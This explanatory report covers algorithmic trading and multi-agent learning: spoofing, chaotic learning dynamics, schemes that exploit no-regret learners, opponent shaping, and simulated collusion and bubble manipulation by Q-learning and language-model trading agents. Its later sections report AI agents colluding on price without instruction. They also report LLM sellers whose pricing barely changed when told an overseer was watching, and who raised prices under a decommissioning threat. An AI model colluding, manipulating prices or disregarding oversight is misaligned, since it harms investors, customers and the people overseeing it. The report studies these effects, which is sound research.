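Programs could protect themselves by ignoring the order book, but they would lose the useful evidence in it. Suppose a program gains 1 cent a share when it acts on a genuine signal and loses 5 cents when it acts on a false one. It makes money as long as fewer than one signal in six is false. Manipulation can therefore persist if it is rare enough for its victims to keep trusting the signals. Prosecutions prove that spoofing happens, but they are a poor guide to its total cost because they include only the cases somebody noticed.

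### What investors gained from automation

The best evidence in favour of trading algorithms comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange in early 2003. Until then, the specialists who ran trading in each share published the best prices by hand. The exchange automated this a few shares at a time, which gave algorithms quicker feedback and increased algorithmic trading. Because the change reached different shares on different dates, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?*, could separate the effect of the algorithms from other changes in the market.

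The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, particularly for large companies' shares. Losses to better-informed traders also fell, perhaps because market makers that update their prices automatically leave fewer outdated quotes in the order book. Several later studies have also linked high-frequency trading to narrower gaps, but findings on short-term volatility and crashes are mixed.

This is strong evidence that automation can lower trading costs, but not that every kind of fast trading does. Hendershott and colleagues studied any algorithms that traded more after the switch, not just those of high-frequency firms. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic markets brought clear improvements, but note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms measured their speed in milliseconds or longer units. The benefit to investors of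 the later competition over microseconds is much less clear.

### Cheaper trades that still lose money

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a dispute over high-frequency trading. Defenders say it makes markets more efficient and liquid, while critics object that it disadvantages investors who can't afford the equipment. Both can be right, because markets can work better overall even if slower investors are at a disadvantage to faster ones.

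Suppose the saver once gave up 6 cents a share to sell immediately and now gives up 1 cent. On 300 shares, her cost has fallen from $18 to $3, saving her $15. If races account for 17% of the present cost, as in London, an automated market without them would save her another 51 cents. Some economists propose to create such a market by replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions.

The figures for London and Chicago date from 2010 to 2015 and do not measure what a Robinhood customer pays in 2026. She pays no commission on shares, and her order may never reach an exchange. American brokers send most private investors' market orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill the orders themselves, usually at the best exchange price or slightly better. The snipers then cannot trade with her directly. But if races widen the gap between buying and selling prices on the exchange, the benchmark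 for her price gets worse.

Her agent can also undo the saving by trading more, even if no faster firm outwits it. Four sales a year at the old cost of $18 each came to $72. One trade of the same size every working day, at the new cost of $3, comes to about $750 a year.

A limit order doesn't always avoid the cost either. If she offers her 300 shares at $50.01 and an ordinary buyer accepts, she gets $3 more than they are worth. If the futures jump first and a sniper accepts, she sells shares worth $50.06 each and misses out on $15. An agent that needs several seconds to read the news and decide has practically no chance of cancelling in time, while a market maker with the same offer has some.

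## What changes when competing agents learn from one another?

When an agent learns from a rival, the rival changes in response. The agent's behaviour may therefore never settle, and a test against last month's rivals is a poor guide to how it will do next month. A counterparty can also exploit the agent's learning by offering a run of good deals that leads it to accept bad ones later. Most of the evidence is mathematical or comes from simulations, so it shows what can happen more reliably than how often it happens.

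### The $23.7 million book about flies

Even programs that don't learn can push each other's prices to extremes. In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the page for about ten days. His account, which appears in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), gives the actual figures behind the pricing spiral that Manheim used as an example.

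Once a day, a bookseller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to RealClearMarkets' *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), Eisen began watching on 8 April, when bordeebook was asking about $2.2 million. Ten daily rounds at these multipliers lead from that price to the peak, so the dates and prices are consistent. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

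Each rule makes some sense alone. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered it, so its price had to cover that purchase. Eisen mentions no sale at the absurd prices, but he and the people he talked to started thinking about how to profit from knowing what both sellers would charge the next day.

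Anyone who had seen both rules could have predicted the spiral by multiplying two numbers. That calculation doesn't work for agents that learn, because their rules change as they compete.

### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is one of the simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the long-run payoff from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects one entry in the table:

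Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *b*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received and *s′* is the situation it is now in. max Q(*s′*, *b*) is the highest estimate in the table for any action *b* available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves with each update. The part in square brackets is the error, which is the gap between the action's value calculated from the new reward and situation and the previous estimate.

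Suppose an agent is selling a large holding in pieces, and its estimate for selling 100 shares in a quiet market is 18. It sells them, receives a reward of 10, and reaches a situation where its best estimate is 20. If γ is 0.9, the action now looks worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. The error is 10, so with α at 0.1 the estimate rises from 18 to 19. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries one at random in case its estimates are wrong.

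Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the true values for a single learner in a fixed environment, where the chances of each reward and each next situation depend only on *s* and *a*. The proof requires that the learner keep trying every action in every situation and that α shrink at a suitable rate. Because the environment is fixed, luck averages out over many trials. The remaining errors shrink because the agent discounts the future. If the worst entry in the table is wrong by 10 and γ is 0.9, the average corrected value is wrong by at most 9, and this limit falls with every further pass.

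When another agent is also learning, the reward depends partly on what that agent does, which changes as it learns. The first agent averages payoffs earned against earlier versions of its rival, and the table has no fixed set of true values to approach. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that other learners break the assumption behind the method, but they use it anyway, as many researchers do. Agents may still settle even though the proof no longer applies. In some simulations, Q-learning sellers settle on high prices, which benefits the sellers and hurts their customers.

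### Matching pennies on Monday mornings

Suppose the investor who sells every Monday and the firm that has spotted her pattern both switch to learned agents. Her agent can sell at the opening bell or at noon. The firm gains a dollar from her if its agent guesses the time and loses a dollar to her if it doesn't. Game theorists call this matching pennies. In its only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, each agent picks one of the two times at random with equal probability.

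Simple learners tend to chase each other around that equilibrium. While the investor's agent favours the bell, the firm's agent learns to wait there. Its losses push the investor's agent towards noon, the firm's agent follows, and the investor's agent drifts back to the bell. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, simulated 50,000 rounds of a version of this game with uneven payoffs. Each agent's probabilities of choosing its two options never stopped swinging. Over the whole run, though, one agent chose its first option 66.5% of the time and the other 40.5%, close to the equilibrium values of 66.7% and 40%.

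So an agent's behaviour can look right on average but not at any given moment. For example, an agent that sells at the bell on half the Mondays in a year may do so on every Monday in March. A firm that has worked out the cycle may be able to profit from it, depending on how the agent learns.

Another, more general reason not to expect agents to find an equilibrium is the difficulty of calculating one. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that under standard assumptions about computing, no method can calculate a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time, even when all the payoffs are known. Agents learning by trial and error therefore cannot generally find one quickly either.

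### Chaos in games with many players

Learning can also be chaotic, meaning that behavior never settles into a repeating cycle and tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict what the agents will do much later. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied how common this is. They drew the payoffs of a game at random, kept them fixed, and let the players learn. Each player scored every action by what it would have earned in earlier rounds, gave less weight to older rounds, and chose high-scoring actions more often.

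When players forgot quickly relative to how strongly they reacted to scores, play settled at a single point. When players had long memories, play was often chaotic if their interests conflicted and usually settled at one of many possible points if their interests were similar. In one simulation of three players with 20 actions each, the chance that a player chose a given action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

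Play was less likely to settle when there were more players. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, play became chaotic only in the limiting case where the players' memories never fade. With three or more players, it became chaotic over a range of memory lengths. Sanders and colleagues calculated that the set of conditions under which play reliably settles at a single point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

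That last result rests more on mathematics than on simulation, because simulating even ten players with ten actions each would need 100 billion random payoffs. It also assumes that each player has very many actions. Real markets are not random games, and their rules may make behaviour more or less steady. The result is a good reason not to assume that many learning agents will settle into stable behaviour, but it is not evidence that share prices are chaotic.

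### What "no regret" promises

If agents cannot count on reaching an equilibrium, their developers may aim for a more modest guarantee. An agent's regret after *T* rounds is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single action throughout:

Regret = maxₐ Σ *u*ₜ(*a*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*a*ₜ)

Here *u*ₜ(*a*) is the payoff from action *a* in round *t*, *a*ₜ is the action the agent took, and both sums run over all *T* rounds. An agent is a no-regret learner if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, whatever its opponents do.

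An agent that always repeats whichever action has done best so far is not guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed action. Hartline shows that an opponent who can predict the agent's choice can make that choice score zero and every other choice score one point in every round. The agent then scores nothing, while some fixed action would have scored at least half a point a round. The same is true of any agent that never randomises.

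Exponential weights, a standard no-regret method, chooses each action with a probability that rises with the action's past payoffs. With *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and *h*, its regret per round over *T* rounds is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *T*). For ten actions, payoffs of up to $1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 3 cents a round.

This assurance is weak because the agent compares its results only with those it would have had by repeating one action, and it takes the opponent's moves as given. A clever opponent may have chosen those moves because of how the agent learns.

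Exponential weights and several other popular methods are also "mean-based", meaning that they nearly always choose the action that has worked best on average since the start. Formally, if one action's total payoff so far trails another's by more than δ*T*, a mean-based learner chooses the trailing action with probability at most δ, where δ is a small number that shrinks as *T* grows. A counterparty can therefore let an action work well for the learner at first, then take advantage of the learner while it keeps choosing that action because of its past results.

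### How a seller can overcharge a buyer that learns

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, worked out how much a seller can gain this way. Their main example is advertising, where firms bid for slots beside search results many times a day and often leave the bidding to software.

Suppose an agent bids for 1,200 slots, one at a time, with no rival bidders. Half the slots are worth 25 cents to its principal, a quarter are worth 50 cents, and a quarter are worth $1. The agent knows each slot's value before it bids. The slots are worth 50 cents on average, or about $600 in total. A seller who has to keep to a single price can earn about $300, whether it sells every slot at 25 cents, half of them at 50 cents, or a quarter of them at $1.

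Now suppose the seller knows the agent is mean-based. The seller accepts only bids of $1, and charges the winner nothing for each of the first 600 slots and the full dollar for each of the last 600.

The agent keeps a separate record for slots of each value. On the $1 slots, bidding never loses money. On the 50-cent slots, bidding gains 50 cents a time in the first half and loses 50 cents a time in the second, so the record stays positive until the end and the agent keeps buying. On the 25-cent slots, it gains 25 cents a time and then loses 75, so by slot 800 the losses have cancelled the gains from the 600 free slots, and the agent stops buying 25-cent slots. The seller collects $200 on slots 601 to 800, when the agent buys everything, and about $200 on the last 400, when it buys half. The total of about $400 is a third more than the best fixed price would earn. The agent's principal ends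 up with about $150, all of it from the free $1 slots.

With enough rounds, the seller can get as close as it likes to the full $600 by adding more possible bids, each with a free period followed by overcharging. Braverman and colleagues time these periods so that the agent buys every slot, whatever the slot is worth, and ends with almost no net gain. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs or which mean-based method the agent uses. Competition among buyers doesn't prevent this. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) designed an auction that takes the full expected value from several mean-based buyers at once.

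Braverman and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps paying $1 for something worth 50 cents looks absurd only to somebody who knows the seller's plan. The agent cannot tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary, and over its long record, buying has been the better choice.

A person who looked at the bills would probably notice much sooner. The scheme also needs a seller without competitors and a buyer that never resets its record. Braverman and colleagues cite some evidence that real bidders resemble no-regret learners, from a study of advertisers on the search engine Bing whose bids were largely consistent with such learning. The study isn't evidence that the bidders were mean-based or that anyone exploited them.

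A ban on bidding more than a slot is worth would help a good deal, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem. In this example the seller could still earn about $350. It would accept only bids of at least 50 cents for the first 400 slots and then accept 25 cents as well, always charging the agent its bid. The agent would keep bidding 50 cents for the $1 slots to the end, because that bid had the better record.

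### A stricter way to keep score

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, looked in ordinary two-player games for the weakness that makes such schemes possible. In the game below, an exploiter chooses the row and a mean-based learner chooses the column. Each cell lists the exploiter's payoff first and the learner's second, and ε is a very small positive number.

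| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the exploiter plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half Left has the best record, so the learner plays it. In the second half Left loses a point a round, its record soon falls below zero, and the learner moves to Right, whose record is zero. Middle would now earn the learner a point a round, but its record after the first half is −500, and it takes the rest of the game to recover. The exploiter collects 2 points in nearly every round of the second half and finishes with almost 1,000.

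The learner finishes with about zero points and has no regret, because no single action would have earned more over the whole game. Regret does not count the 500 points that the learner could have earned by playing Middle in the second half.

Swap regret detects them by checking, for each action the agent played, whether another action would have done better in those same rounds. In the rounds the agent spent on Right, Middle would have earned about 500 more points. Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner starts a new record when it moves to Right, so Middle looks attractive immediately, whatever happened earlier.

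Deng and colleagues proved that a no-swap-regret learner limits the exploiter's long-run average to the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other side respond in its own best interest. In the game above, that value is zero, whereas the exploiter averages nearly 1 point a round against the mean-based learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows conversely that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an exploiter can beat the Stackelberg value by a wide margin. Developers can get the protection of low swap regret fairly easily, because a known method converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

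Even with the cap, the exploiter can secure roughly the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, and in some games that value leaves the learner with very little. The protection can also take a long time to work. If a mistake costs the learner a hundredth of a cent a round but earns the exploiter a dollar, the learner may repeat it for many rounds before its swap regret becomes noticeable. According to Hartline, games with changing private information, like the advertising auction, need a stronger condition than no swap regret. Braverman and colleagues designed a buyer for that auction that also checks whether it would have done better, when a slot is worth 50 cents, by bidding as it does for a 25-cent slot. The seller can earn little more from this buyer than the $300 from a fixed price.

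Deng and colleagues found that when the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same total, an exploiter can get no more than the Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner. The investor and the firm guessing about Monday mornings are in a game of this kind, so a no-regret agent need not lose anything in the long run by cycling. The advertising auction is different because an unsold slot is wasted, which changes the total. Facing more learners doesn't always help the exploiter. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an exploiter facing two no-regret learners gets less than the Stackelberg value.

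### Lying to your own agent

The exploiter in these results controls every move. Kolumbus and Nisan instead studied what happens when everybody uses a no-regret agent and can influence it only through the instructions they give it. They found that people can often do better by lying to their own agents than by telling them the truth.

In one example, two firms make the same product, and the market price falls as their total output rises. Each firm tells its agent what a unit costs to make, and the agents then learn how much to produce. Suppose each firm earns a profit of $200 when both report honestly. If one firm instead reports three quarters of its true cost, its agent produces more, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The first firm's profit rises to $225, while the honest firm's falls to about $112.

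If both firms choose their best lies, each reports 80% of its true cost and earns $144, less than if both had told the truth. Their customers benefit from the lower price. (Kolumbus and Nisan give the profits as 1/36, 1/32 and 1/50, which are scaled up here.)

The effect depends on the game. In the uneven version of matching pennies, one player can raise its average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by understating how much it gains from a win, but if both players choose their best lies, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. In another example, both players gain. Kolumbus and Nisan also report that learning agents reverse a classic result about second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but those who bid through learning agents can gain by misstating its value.

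So an agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still leave an honest user worse off than a user who knows how agents respond to one another. These results are long-run averages from small, well-understood games, and real users would need to know a lot about their rivals to work out which lie would help them.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

The exploiters described so far rely on a person who has analysed the game. Researchers have also built agents that themselves account for how the other side learns, an approach called opponent shaping. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018).

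An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. Foerster's agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning update. That update depends partly on θ₁, so the agent can choose its behaviour to influence what the opponent learns next.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two ordinary learners ended up betraying each other, while two shaping agents learned to cooperate by copying each other's last move. Against an ordinary learner, a shaping agent earned more than another ordinary learner would have.

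This version looks only a step or so ahead and needs to know or estimate how the opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, by Chris Lu and colleagues (2022), removed much of that requirement by having an agent treat the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and practise it many times. The resulting agent exploited ordinary learners almost as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it learned extortion, a strategy that rewards the opponent for cooperating but keeps most of the gains. Two copies of the agent cooperated with each other.

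If trading worked the same way, shaping agents would cooperate with one another at the expense of everyone with a simpler agent. But the tests used small games and opponents that kept learning as they played. Many language-model agents trade with a fixed underlying model, so a shaping agent has less influence over them, although they may still adapt to what they have read or noted down earlier.

### Learning to keep others out

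Agents can also learn to gain at others' expense without modelling them. Perolat and colleagues put 12 agents in a simple video game where they collected apples. Apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, but did not grow back at all once a patch was bare. Each round lasted about 1,000 steps, and any agent could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. The agents learned separately, using a form of Q-learning that has a neural network instead of a table.

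At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 rounds, every agent had become so good at collecting apples that together they stripped the patches bare. At the worst point they gathered less than half as many apples per round as when they had moved at random, and nearly all of them were worse off.

From about round 1,500, agents learned to remove competitors with a beam when apples were scarce. They fired it more and more often, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level because fewer agents were picking at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues took the beam away, the agents used up the apples much faster.

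In another test, only one of the 12 agents could fire. It learned to guard a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, who mostly ruined the rest of the map. When all the agents could fire and the map was divided into rooms with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the rooms were equally rich, but never did if one room was richer than the rest. On open maps, learning this first brought no lasting advantage.

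The result suggests that whether an early lead lasts depends on how easily the leader can shut others out, as well as on how well its agent learns. The agents were rewarded only for collecting apples and were not told to exclude anyone. The comparison with trading is limited, because a trading firm cannot lawfully switch off a rival.

The agents of 2017 also had no way to talk. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave a similar problem to language-model agents, which shared a fishery, a pasture or a river and could discuss how much to take. Most of the models used up the resource, and even the best one kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was critical in the runs that succeeded. Those models are more than two years old, so the failure rate is out of date, but agents that can talk can still make and break agreements, which the 2017 agents could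 not.

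## Can trading agents learn to collude or manipulate prices without being told to?

In simulations, trading agents rewarded only for their own profit have learned to hold back from competing with one another. More advanced agents have learned to push up a price together and then sell to investors who follow the trend. Nobody has shown either behaviour in a real financial market, partly because outsiders can't see which firms use which algorithms. The best real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations.

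### Shops and petrol stations

Tacit collusion means that competitors hold back from competing without any agreement or communication. Economists long thought people would struggle to keep this up, because each firm gains by undercutting the others.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated firms that sold similar products and let Q-learning agents, which keep a table of estimated payoffs for each action, set their prices. The agents could see the previous round's prices but could not send messages. Their profits usually ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

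The researchers then forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices rose back to their earlier levels. Economists call this response punishment because it makes undercutting unprofitable. The agents were not programmed to punish, and they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to do it.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station changed its prices. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both had adopted the software. In a 2020 draft of the study, the rise was 28% and began about a year after both stations had switched, which would fit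 slow learning. But the study cannot show what the software did, and a simple rule that matches the rival's price might also raise margins.

### Two speculators who know what a contract is worth

Collusion should be harder in a financial market, where a trader usually sees prices but not who is behind the orders. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to find out whether Q-learning agents could manage it anyway. In each period a new contract, such as an option about to expire, goes on sale to four kinds of participant:

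- Speculators know exactly what the contract will pay. There are two in the main experiments, and each leaves its trading to an agent.
- Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the contract's value. A saver who sells because she needs cash is a noise trader.
- Investors who ignore news buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders but not who sent them. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding contracts against the cost of pricing them wrongly.

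The speculators' own orders move the price against them. Suppose a contract that usually pays $50 will pay $56 this time, and each contract a speculator buys raises the price by a cent from $50. If two speculators compete, each buys 200, the price rises to $54, and each earns $400. In a cartel, each would buy only 150, so the price would rise only to $53 and each would earn $450.

But if one keeps to 150, the other does best by buying 225. The price then goes to $53.75, the cheat earns about $506, and the one that held back earns about $338. The temptation to cheat ought to break up the cartel.

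More generally, let the contract be worth *d* more than its average, let each contract bought raise the price by λ, and let there be *I* speculators. Each buys *d*/((*I* + 1)λ) under competition and *d*/(2*I*λ) in a cartel. Dou and colleagues place the agents' profits between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (agents' profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

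### Punishment when prices are informative

When there was little noise trading, the agents scored about 0.75 on average over 1,000 runs. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. They chose among 15 order sizes and remembered only the previous period's price and value.

Dou and colleagues explain this by a price trigger. Each agent orders cautiously as long as the last price was moderate. If the price moved further than cautious orders would normally move it, both agents order aggressively for a period or two. This lowers both agents' profits, so an agent that orders aggressively while the other is cautious earns less in the periods that follow.

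Three tests support this explanation. First, after the agents had finished learning, the researchers disturbed the price with a false noise order. A disturbance of 0.25% of the speculators' usual order had no effect on average, while disturbances of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar burst of aggressive trading. Second, they forced one agent to order more than usual for a single period. That agent gained at the other's expense, then both traded aggressively and earned less. Third, they removed the last price from the agents' memory, and the extra profit disappeared.

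Agents can learn to collude without knowing that they have rivals. Early in training they order at random, and against a random rival an aggressive order does best on average. As the experimenting fades, both agents order aggressively, prices become extreme, and each agent's table of estimated payoffs assigns a low value to extreme prices. An aggressive order after a moderate price leads to an extreme price, so its estimated payoff falls too, until it is below that of a cautious order. Cautious orders then keep prices moderate. After an extreme price, an aggressive order still has the highest estimated payoff, so both agents order aggressively, which acts as the punishment for abandoning cautious orders.

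The trigger works only if the price reveals what the speculators did. It fails when noise traders' orders are much larger than the speculators' orders. It also fails when few investors ignore news, whatever the level of noise, because the market maker then focuses on estimating the contract's true value. To hide what they know, the speculators have to trade so cautiously that the price reveals little about their orders.

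### Caution learned from bad luck

The agents' profits were nevertheless well above the competitive level when noise was high. This time the cause was a mistake in learning.

Suppose an aggressive order earns $12 on average and a cautious one earns $10. The aggressive order's results vary more, because a random price change affects every contract in it. If a run of bad luck lowers its estimated payoff to $8, the agent stops using it, so the estimate stays at $8. If a run of good luck raises the estimate to $16, the agent keeps using the order and the estimate drifts back towards $12. The next bad run may then push it below $10. Over millions of periods, both agents end up using cautious orders and so leave each other more profit.

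Dou and colleagues call the two routes collusion through "artificial intelligence" and through "artificial stupidity". In the noisy market, an agent did not respond when its rival suddenly ordered more, even though it lost money. The weight agents gave to future profits also had little effect on collusion there, but in the quiet market, agents colluded more when they gave future profits more weight.

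Researchers disagree about whether the second kind counts as collusion. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) simulated agents that bought, stored and sold electricity, and showed that apparently collusive behaviour could come from poor exploration rather than sophistication. An investor who gets a worse price may not care what caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Dou and colleagues' noisy market became much more competitive, with scores of 0.1 to 0.2, when the agents gave each new result a weight of 0.1% in their estimates instead of 1%. Better learning corrects a learning mistake, but it may do nothing about the price trigger, which depends on agents correctly learning that aggression is followed by low profits.

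### How much the other investors lost

In the quiet market, each of the two speculators earned about 54 units of money per period. The investors who ignored news lost about 108, and everybody else roughly broke even. By the model's formulas, two competing speculators would have earned about 49 each at these settings, so collusion accounts for roughly 10 of the 108. The investors would have lost the other 98 anyway by trading against better-informed traders.

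In the noisy market, the speculators again earned about 54 each, while the investors who ignored news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. With two and a half times as much noise, the noise traders lost about 125 and the investors who ignored news gained 16. The noise traders would have lost about as much if the speculators had competed, although Dou and colleagues describe them as a source of the collusive profits. At these settings, noise traders lose money because their own orders move the price. Their average loss is the variance of their orders times the price impact, which is 100² × 1/500 = 20 in the first case and 250² × 1/500 = 125 in the second.

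So a saver who sells because she needs cash might lose little to this kind of collusion, since she is as likely to sell after bad news as after good. The losses fall on people who regularly trade against informed traders, such as those who buy because a price looks low on a chart.

Collusion also makes prices less useful to everyone who relies on them. In the example, the cartel's price of $53 is $3 away from the true value, compared with $2 under competition. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by how much speculators' orders vary relative to noise traders' orders. A cartel whose orders are a quarter smaller scores 44% lower on this measure, if the price impact stays the same. Collusion reduced liquidity in the simulations, as measured by how much of an extra random order the market maker has to absorb. In both the quiet and the noisy market, prices became more informative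 and liquidity improved as the number of speculators rose from two to nine.

### When one speculator has the better agent

In most of these experiments, both speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues also tested pairs in which one agent gave more weight to new results than the other. Giving new results less weight makes an agent learn more slowly, but it is also less affected by chance results.

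In the quiet market, the agents colluded despite these differences, but in the noisy market the better learner profited at the expense of the worse one. Two easily misled agents scored about 0.8 each, while two careful agents scored only about 0.2 each. When a careful agent faced an easily misled one, the careful agent scored 1.2, more than a cartel member would earn, and the other scored 0.1.

So a speculator gains if it alone upgrades its agent, but if both speculators upgrade, both lose. Dou and colleagues argue that this could keep everyone on basic algorithms, and when they let agents choose their own learning weights, the agents did settle on crude ones. Trading firms would probably upgrade anyway, because their engineers choose the software and profit from any lead over rivals, and a newcomer has no stake in the existing arrangement.

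### Bubbles built by agents that plan

In the first paper's market, a contract expires before anyone can resell it. A second paper by the same three researchers deals with a more damaging strategy, in which speculators buy together to push a price above its true value and then sell to investors who arrive late. Speculators can also do the reverse and drive a price too low.

The agents in the first paper used Q-learning that only responds to earlier outcomes, which Goldstein calls "reactive Q-learning" in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*. The agents in the second paper used "coupled Q-learning", which adds some structure that lets an agent anticipate how events will develop and plan for them. Planning matters because buying an overpriced share is profitable only if it attracts buyers to whom the agent can sell later.

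For example, good news might raise a share's true value from $50 to $52. The speculators buy until the price reaches $54. Trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, then push it to $57, while the speculators sell to them. Arbitrageurs would normally bet against an overpriced share, but they have too little money to stop the rise. When the price returns to $52, a trend follower who bought 300 shares at $56 has lost $1,200.

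Speculators who plan to inflate a bubble together and then sell face two obstacles that ordinary collusion doesn't, according to Dou (2026) in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others, so no one has a reason to stick to the plan just when it is about to pay off. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish anyone who failed to buy. The agents overcame both obstacles with layered price triggers, again without communicating. They settled on this strategy when trend following was strong. In slides on the same work, Goldstein (2026) says the joint sale leads to a "crash-like reversal".

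Trend followers bear most of the loss. They could include private investors who never chase a rising share, because an investor with a stop-loss order also sells after a fall. Momentum ignition, the manipulation described earlier, exploits the same reactions to price moves, but a person plans it. Here the developer asks the agent only for profit, which makes it hard to apply laws that depend on intent or agreement.

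It is unclear how large the losses are or how strong trend following has to be, and the result comes from a working paper that other researchers have not yet replicated.

### Sellers built on language models

Language models don't need long training in a particular market, because they have already learned a lot from text, including a good deal about price wars and cartels. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents running on GPT-4 into a pricing game like Calvano's and asked them to pursue long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents were charging more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above that level, and the agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war.

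*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that more closely resembled an exchange. Five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot a round. In the basic version, the sellers could message one another once a round, and nothing in their instructions suggested using the messages to collude.

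The researchers varied the conditions. Sometimes they removed the messages. Sometimes they added a warning that an overseer was reading them, or a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that failed to keep profit margins up. These are the averages for GPT-4.1 sellers:

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
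| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and executive's threat | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could message each other asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and another language model that graded their reasoning found more signs of coordination. But the averages imply that they made only about half as many sales as sellers who could not communicate, and so earned less in total. Buyers lost less from the price than from the missed trades, each of which would have created $20 of value for buyer and seller to divide. With only ten sessions per condition, the uncertainty ranges for prices with and without messages overlap.

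The executive's threat had a much larger effect than the messages, and the overseer made almost no difference when the threat was present. The threat included no instruction to collude, but it made a high price per sale the agents' main concern. A brokerage customer who tells an agent never to accept a bad price may be giving a milder instruction of the same kind.

The choice of model also affected prices. Agrawal and colleagues found that sellers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised more readily than those using GPT-4.1, trading at an average price of $88.63 compared with $91.44. A mixed group traded at $89.37. Both models date from early 2025, and more capable ones may be better at keeping prices high without losing sales.

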